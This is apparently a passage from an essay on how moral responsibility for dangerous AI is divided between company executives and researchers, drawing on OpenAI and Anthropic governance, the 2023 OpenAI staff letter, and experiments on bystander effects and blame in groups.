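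A threat to take back what someone has already earned comes closer to compulsion. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested shares, according to a 2024 Vox investigation quoted by Futurism. Altman apologised and said he had not known about this, but Gizmodo reported that leaked documents suggested he and other executives had signed the terms. OpenAI then told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would, and it released them from the promise.

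Executives may also mislead the people who work for them. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for its competitor Anthropic, stated in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of certain company practices, according to Fortune (2025). If he is right, an employee who stayed because she believed her chief executive has a partial excuse.

### The freedom to speak

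Speaking publicly is often harder for a researcher than leaving. Google DeepMind's contracts forbid staff to criticise the company even after they leave, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google has begun to drop the clause from new contracts but has kept it in old ones, and says it does not plan to enforce it against people who leave. One employee thought that a clause the company could not enforce must be meant to intimidate people.

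OpenAI fired three researchers in the autumn of 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that nobody had yet made public what they shared or with whom. The information may have had nothing to do with a danger to the public. Charlie Bullock, a legal policy specialist, said on social media that California law generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to a private safety group or a newspaper.

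These rules limit how a researcher can warn people, but she can still resign without giving her reasons, as Rotblat did, or report a danger to a government agency. Confidentiality is a better excuse for keeping silent than for continuing to build the model. But it also makes resigning less useful, because a resignation without explanation is unlikely to persuade anyone else.

### Who decides what happens to the work

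In the summer of 1945, a group of scientists asked the US government in the Franck Report to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the bomb project, petitioned President Truman. Neither effort changed the decision. The scientists had been essential to making the bomb, but they had no veto over its use. Posner, in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that they knew the risks better than anyone but felt they lacked the authority to impose limits.

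Anthropic's share structure similarly gives formal power to a few people. Lichtenberg reports that seven of its founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The main exception is the election of a majority of the board, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

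Ordinary shareholders have 49.9% of the general vote, but they lose whenever the founders vote the other way. In such a vote, the founders' share has a Shapley value of 1 and all the other shares together have 0. The public's votes matter only if no majority of the founders agrees, because the founders' share then follows the way the public's votes split.

Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can direct their joint vote. If the founders split 4 to 3, each of the four is decisive. If all seven agree, three would have to change sides before any of the others became decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/4 under Chockler and Halpern's formula. Four people are far fewer than the few hundred researchers on whom frontier AI supposedly depends.

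Owning a controlling vote is different from deciding whether to release a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the board supervises the managers, while executives and staff decide how to build and deploy Claude. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can choose directors who might replace a reckless chief executive, but they do not vote on each model.

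Employees have a small formal role. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a separate class of shares for them that can vote only on limited matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees could therefore affect the outcome of a conflict between the founders and the trust, but their shares do not let them stop a release the founders want.

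Some researchers do have this kind of power. The seven founders include Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, and Christopher Olah, known for his research on the inner workings of AI models. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not in the group that controls the share. Expertise and long service may help someone gain authority but do not guarantee it.

### What the OpenAI letter shows

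OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 that people without formal authority can defeat those who have it. The board fired Altman on a Friday, and by the end of Monday 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* reports that the signatories threatened to join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. The board held out at first, but within days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had removed him had left.

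The threat worked partly because the staff would have been hard to replace all at once. But the success of 747 people does not show that any one of them had much power. If 600 signatures would have been enough, there were 147 to spare, and each signatory's degree of responsibility is 1/148. If the 505 signatures on Monday would have been enough, the degree is 1/243. Each person was decisive only if the board would have resisted 746 employees and given in to 747, which is hard to believe. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the letter may not have been decisive even as a whole.

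The first few signatories probably mattered more than the last few, although the formula gives them all equal weight. Someone who signed when there were only ten names risked her job and made it easier for others to follow. By the time there were 700, signing carried very little risk, and not signing may have been more awkward.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the four directors who removed Altman. The other two board members were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If both would have voted against the removal, it needed all four votes, so Sutskever could have blocked it. On Monday he signed the letter and said he deeply regretted what he had done. His skill had not changed over the weekend, but he now had one of 747 signatures instead of one of four necessary votes, although his change of mind surely counted for more than most signatures.

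The 2023 letter is also better evidence that staff can rescue a chief executive than that they can restrain one. The employees wanted to keep their leader, and a rich company had offered to hire them as a group. Stopping a profitable model against the chief executive's wishes would be much harder. The July 2026 letter on slowing AI development had more than 1,300 signatories, nearly twice as many as the 2023 letter. But Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 10,000 staff, so even if every signatory had worked at one of those companies, only about 13% of their staff would have signed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

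Staff have had more success in changing their companies' politics. Brockman scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised, and employees say they helped to move OpenAI towards supporting regulation (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) also credits the staff with changing Brockman's mind. But Curi reports that executives were also adapting to a public backlash and safety incidents, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers' pressure mattered. None of this shows that an individual researcher could have stopped a model's release.

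### Researchers and executives

Executives are usually more to blame than researchers for releasing a dangerous model because they have more control over that decision. A researcher who understood the danger and kept working has much less of an excuse for helping to build the model, and responsibility for building it is divided among many people, as it was for the bomb. A researcher today usually has less excuse than Byers did, because she has had public warnings and can afford to leave. But the fifth step does not show that she is more responsible than the people who run her company.

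An executive's blame can also grow without reducing a researcher's. Suppose a chief executive hides a failed safety test from his staff. He is more to blame than if he had told them, and they are less to blame because they did not know. If he instead boasts about ignoring the test, he is still to blame, and a researcher who hears him and keeps improving the model becomes more to blame.

The same is true of authority. Suppose the chief executive alone decides on releases, and then gives the head of the safety team a veto. If they both approve a dangerous model, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a degree of responsibility of 1, since either could have stopped it. The safety head's degree has risen from 0 to 1, and the chief executive's has stayed at 1. Under the Shapley value, the chief executive's share falls from 1 to 1/2, although he approved the same model and could still have refused.

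## Experiments on responsibility in groups

If the argument for concentration is right about how people think, members of a small team should feel more responsible for its results than members of a large one, behave more carefully, and get more of the blame when something goes wrong. Psychologists and economists have studied all three effects in groups, and they do not always change together.

### Bystanders who could have helped

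In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, the police file later showed that some had tried to help. But the original story led two psychologists to ask whether the neighbours had held back because there were so many of them.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to choke and beg for help. Every voice except the subject's was a recording. Some subjects thought only they could hear him, and others thought one or four more students were listening. Only one microphone worked at a time, so subjects could not find out what anyone else was doing.

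Of the subjects who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the speaker's microphone cut out, about two minutes after he started speaking. The rate was 62% with one other listener and 31% with four. The experiment was small, with only 13 subjects each in the first and last groups.

The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Those in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did. Darley and Latané attributed the results to a weaker feeling of personal responsibility, but they inferred that feeling from the students' behaviour. The students' answers about what they had been thinking did not differ significantly between the groups.

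People can also feel less responsible without planning to act differently. In a Spanish study, *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, participants imagined witnessing such violence. Those who imagined being the only witness thought they had more responsibility to intervene than those who imagined others there. Both groups mostly intended to respond in the same way, although those who imagined other witnesses were more likely to say they would do nothing because it was not their concern.

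Later research has confirmed that people tend to help less when others are present. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the bystanders were not strangers. In the street experiment *Be Responsible?*, a researcher dropped pens near 259 pedestrians. About 59% helped pick them up when nobody else was there, compared with 42% when three other people stood by and did nothing.

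If five listeners decide independently and each has a 31% chance of going for help, a victim is about as likely to get help from the group as from a single listener. The chance that at least one of the five goes is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, compared with 85% for one listener. But the group's help comes later. By a similar calculation, Darley and Latané found that a single listener would have helped within 45 seconds about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have helped by then.

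Evidence from real emergencies looks more encouraging still. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and the odds of this rose by about a tenth with each extra bystander. But on average fewer than four of the 16 bystanders intervened, so most people still left it to someone else. The footage cannot show whether the same people would have done more alone, or how responsible they felt.

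### Taking money for a mouse's life

A bystander fails to prevent a harm that somebody or something else causes. AI researchers are more like the subjects in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019), who could earn money by causing harm themselves. The economists showed 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, a video of mice being gassed, then offered them €10 each to have healthy mice killed the same way.

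About half the subjects decided alone, each choosing between the money and the life of one mouse. The others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. All members chose at the same time, and each who agreed to the killing received €10 whatever the others did. If even one member agreed, all eight mice died.

Of the subjects who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, even though a group member's choice could kill eight mice instead of one. If groups made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Because one acceptance was enough to kill all eight of a group's mice, every mouse in all 16 groups died. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved many of them, but the subjects learned this only afterwards.

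A group member was decisive only if the other seven all refused. Falk and colleagues asked each member how likely this was, and those who gave a lower answer were much more likely to take the money. That could be because people who want the money persuade themselves that they have no influence. To check, the economists ran a similar experiment with donations and asked 87 people who had not taken part to estimate the same probability. The outsiders' estimates were about the same as the group members'.

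Both estimates were far too high. About 42% of members in the donation experiment refused the money, so the chance that seven others would all refuse was 0.417⁷, or about 0.2%. If anything, the people who took the money underestimated how powerless they were.

In the donation experiment, students could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled everyone's donation. When the economists repeated the experiment without warning, the share who kept the money barely changed among students deciding alone but rose to 71% in the groups, whose members by then knew that somebody had cancelled the first donation.

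Other groups chose one at a time, and each student could see the earlier choices. In these groups, 32% took the money while the donation was still intact, and 95% did once someone had cancelled it. Among the members of the mouse groups who thought their choice had no chance of being decisive, 17.9% still turned down the money, much as Rotblat left Los Alamos knowing that the others would finish the bomb.

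The results depend on the decision rule as well as the number of people. If all eight members had needed to agree before any mouse died, any one of them could have saved the mice by refusing. Some might still have taken the money, hoping that somebody else would refuse. A company that gives several managers a veto over a dangerous model could have the same problem, because each might rely on the others to block it.

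### How people assign blame in teams

In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) asked 40 people to judge players in a team game. Each player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times before time ran out. Some teams needed every player to succeed, some needed only one, and others combined the two rules. Before the game, participants rated how critical one player, A, was to the team. They then saw the results and rated how responsible A was for them.

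Players received clearly higher responsibility ratings when they were decisive. In one set of games, A was always equally critical beforehand, but the other players' results varied. A's average rating was 48 out of 100 when two of those results would have had to change to make A decisive, 58 when one would have had to change, and between 82 and 90 when A was already decisive. These ratings rise in the same order as Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, but far less steeply.

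The ratings also depended on how critical A was beforehand. In two games in which A was equally close to being decisive, participants gave A an average rating of 66 in the game where A had been more critical and 25 in the other. Together, the two factors predicted the ratings much better than either did alone.

Sometimes they conflict. Suppose all four members of a team, including A, fail. If one success would have been enough, every member was decisive, because any one of them could have won the game by succeeding. If all four had to succeed, nobody was decisive, because the team would have lost even if one of them had succeeded. Yet participants blamed A more in the second case. They seem to have cared that A's success had been necessary from the start.

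This gives some support to the idea that people who are hard to replace get more of the blame, but much less to the idea that people in small teams do. Participants thought a player was less critical in a larger team only if the other players could cover for her. They thought a player who had to succeed was highly critical regardless of the team's size.

People also partly excuse a group member's failure when a teammate's success makes it harmless. In *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012), one team needed successes from both C and D, and from at least one of A and B. When A and two others failed, participants blamed A less if the successful player was B, who could substitute for A, than if it was C. Dividing a fixed amount of blame equally among the three who failed would have given A a third in both cases.

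People also care about how well someone performed. In an earlier game that Lagnado and colleagues describe, players had to estimate the number of triangles in a picture, and a team could lose if anyone was wrong by more than two. Participants blamed a player who was wrong by four more than one who was wrong by three, though both errors had the same effect on the result.

Keshmirian and Hemmatian (2022) found that participants punished people who had killed together less than people who had killed alone, because they saw each member of the group as less of a cause of the death. Ludwig holds that each of ten attackers is as guilty as a lone killer, partly on the grounds that the opposite view seems absurd. That argument is less persuasive if many people judge as though the opposite view were true, though Ludwig could reply that the participants were mistaken.

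The reduction disappeared when the attempt to kill failed. People may therefore be more willing to divide blame among a group for actual harm than for attempted harm. If so, working in a group may shield AI researchers from blame less than it shielded the bomb's builders, since critics mostly accuse the researchers of taking a risk. The comparison is loose, though, because the people in the failed attempts meant to kill, unlike the researchers.

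### Blame for harm caused by AI

When an AI system does harm, people can blame the system as well as those who made or used it. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, each of which asked 200 people about bail decisions. Participants blamed AI systems and human officials to a similar degree for the same decisions, but they gave the humans more forward-looking responsibility, such as the duty to make sure a defendant's rights were protected.

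In three later studies with 1,153 participants, the same researchers compared how much people blamed designers, users and AI systems (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023, *Blaming Humans and Machines*). Participants blamed designers and users heavily for harmful decisions. Blame for designers depended mainly on whether the decision seemed unfair, while blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed. When a system explained its decision in an openly discriminatory way, for example by referring to someone's race, participants blamed its designers and users more but did not blame the system more.

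Participants disagreed about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. Those who thought it did blamed the AI system as much as they blamed the people. A company that presents a disaster as its model's decision might therefore escape some public blame, at least among people who think machines can deserve blame.

These studies treat a system's designers as one party, so they cannot show how people would divide blame between a company, its chief executive and a researcher. They also concern harm to individuals, such as unfair treatment, and people might judge a catastrophe differently. The team games do not show how people would divide blame within a company either, because their players had no bosses.

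Three police marksmen in London shot a man who had aimed a gun at the police during a siege, and each of their bullets could have killed him. According to Lagnado and colleagues, an inquest found that all three had fired lawfully. The jury criticised the police command and its handling of the siege, but did not conclude that these failings had contributed to the death. People may similarly direct their criticism at an AI company's leaders, even when the researchers' part in the harm is easier to trace.

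### From groups of eight to teams of hundreds

In these experiments, being in a group changed people's behavior even when the group was far smaller than a core AI team of a few hundred. Students were slower to help when they thought even one other person was listening, and more people accepted money for killing mice when they were in a group of eight. None of the experiments compared a group of 300 with one of half a million, so they provide no evidence that an AI researcher feels more responsible than a machinist on the Manhattan Project did.

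With subjects like those in Bonn, a person's chance of being decisive is already close to zero in a group of eight, so a larger group may not lower it much. Size matters more when people are more scrupulous. Suppose a manager needs one volunteer to switch off a safety check, and each employee has a 99% chance of refusing. In a group of eight, the chance that the other seven would all refuse is 93%. In a team of 300, the chance that the other 299 would all refuse is 5%, so an employee who refuses can reasonably expect someone else to agree.

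*Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) describes a 1989 study by the psychologist Norbert Kerr on contributions to a shared good. Group members thought that their contributions mattered less in larger groups, even when Kerr had set the rules so that this was not true. A researcher whose work is essential might therefore underestimate how much depends on her because she has 300 colleagues.

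Gerstenberg and colleagues found another bias in their own experiments. When participants judged how critical a player was, they considered the player's chance of making the team succeed and ignored the chance of making it fail. If people think about AI the same way, they may see a researcher as critical to a medical breakthrough but overlook her power to cause or prevent a disaster.

The number of people who see a warning is often more relevant than the company's headcount. If only one researcher at a large company reads the results of a safety test, she is like the student who thought nobody else could hear the seizure. If 40 people receive the results by email, each may assume that another has raised the alarm.

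Unlike the students, colleagues know one another and can talk, and both may weaken diffusion of responsibility. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reports that bystanders are better at calming a fight when there are more of them and they coordinate. Seeing what others choose can encourage people, as it probably did with the letter that brought Altman back, but can also discourage them, as it did in the donation experiment.

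### Feeling less responsible and being less responsible

A student who heard the seizure with four other listeners had nearly as much reason to go for help as one who heard it alone. The victim was in the same danger, an assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor, and she had no way of knowing whether anyone else had gone. Even if she felt less responsible, nothing about the emergency reduced her responsibility. If the feeling alone could reduce it, a callous person who felt no responsibility would have none.

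Unlike a feeling, a belief about the facts affects Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame. The members of the mouse groups who expected somebody else to take the money were right, so they can at least make the excuse that Glover examined. But the number of people who acted on that excuse doesn't show whether it is a good one. Surveys of blame don't show this either, because they measure what people think somebody deserves.

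People who know about diffusion can take steps to counter it. A researcher who notices that she is leaving a problem to her colleagues can ask whether any of them has reported it. Her company can follow Thompson's advice and name one person whose job is to report a failed test. That person would be in the same position as the students who thought nobody else was listening. Those students took an average of 52 seconds to go for help, compared with 166 seconds for those who thought four others were listening.
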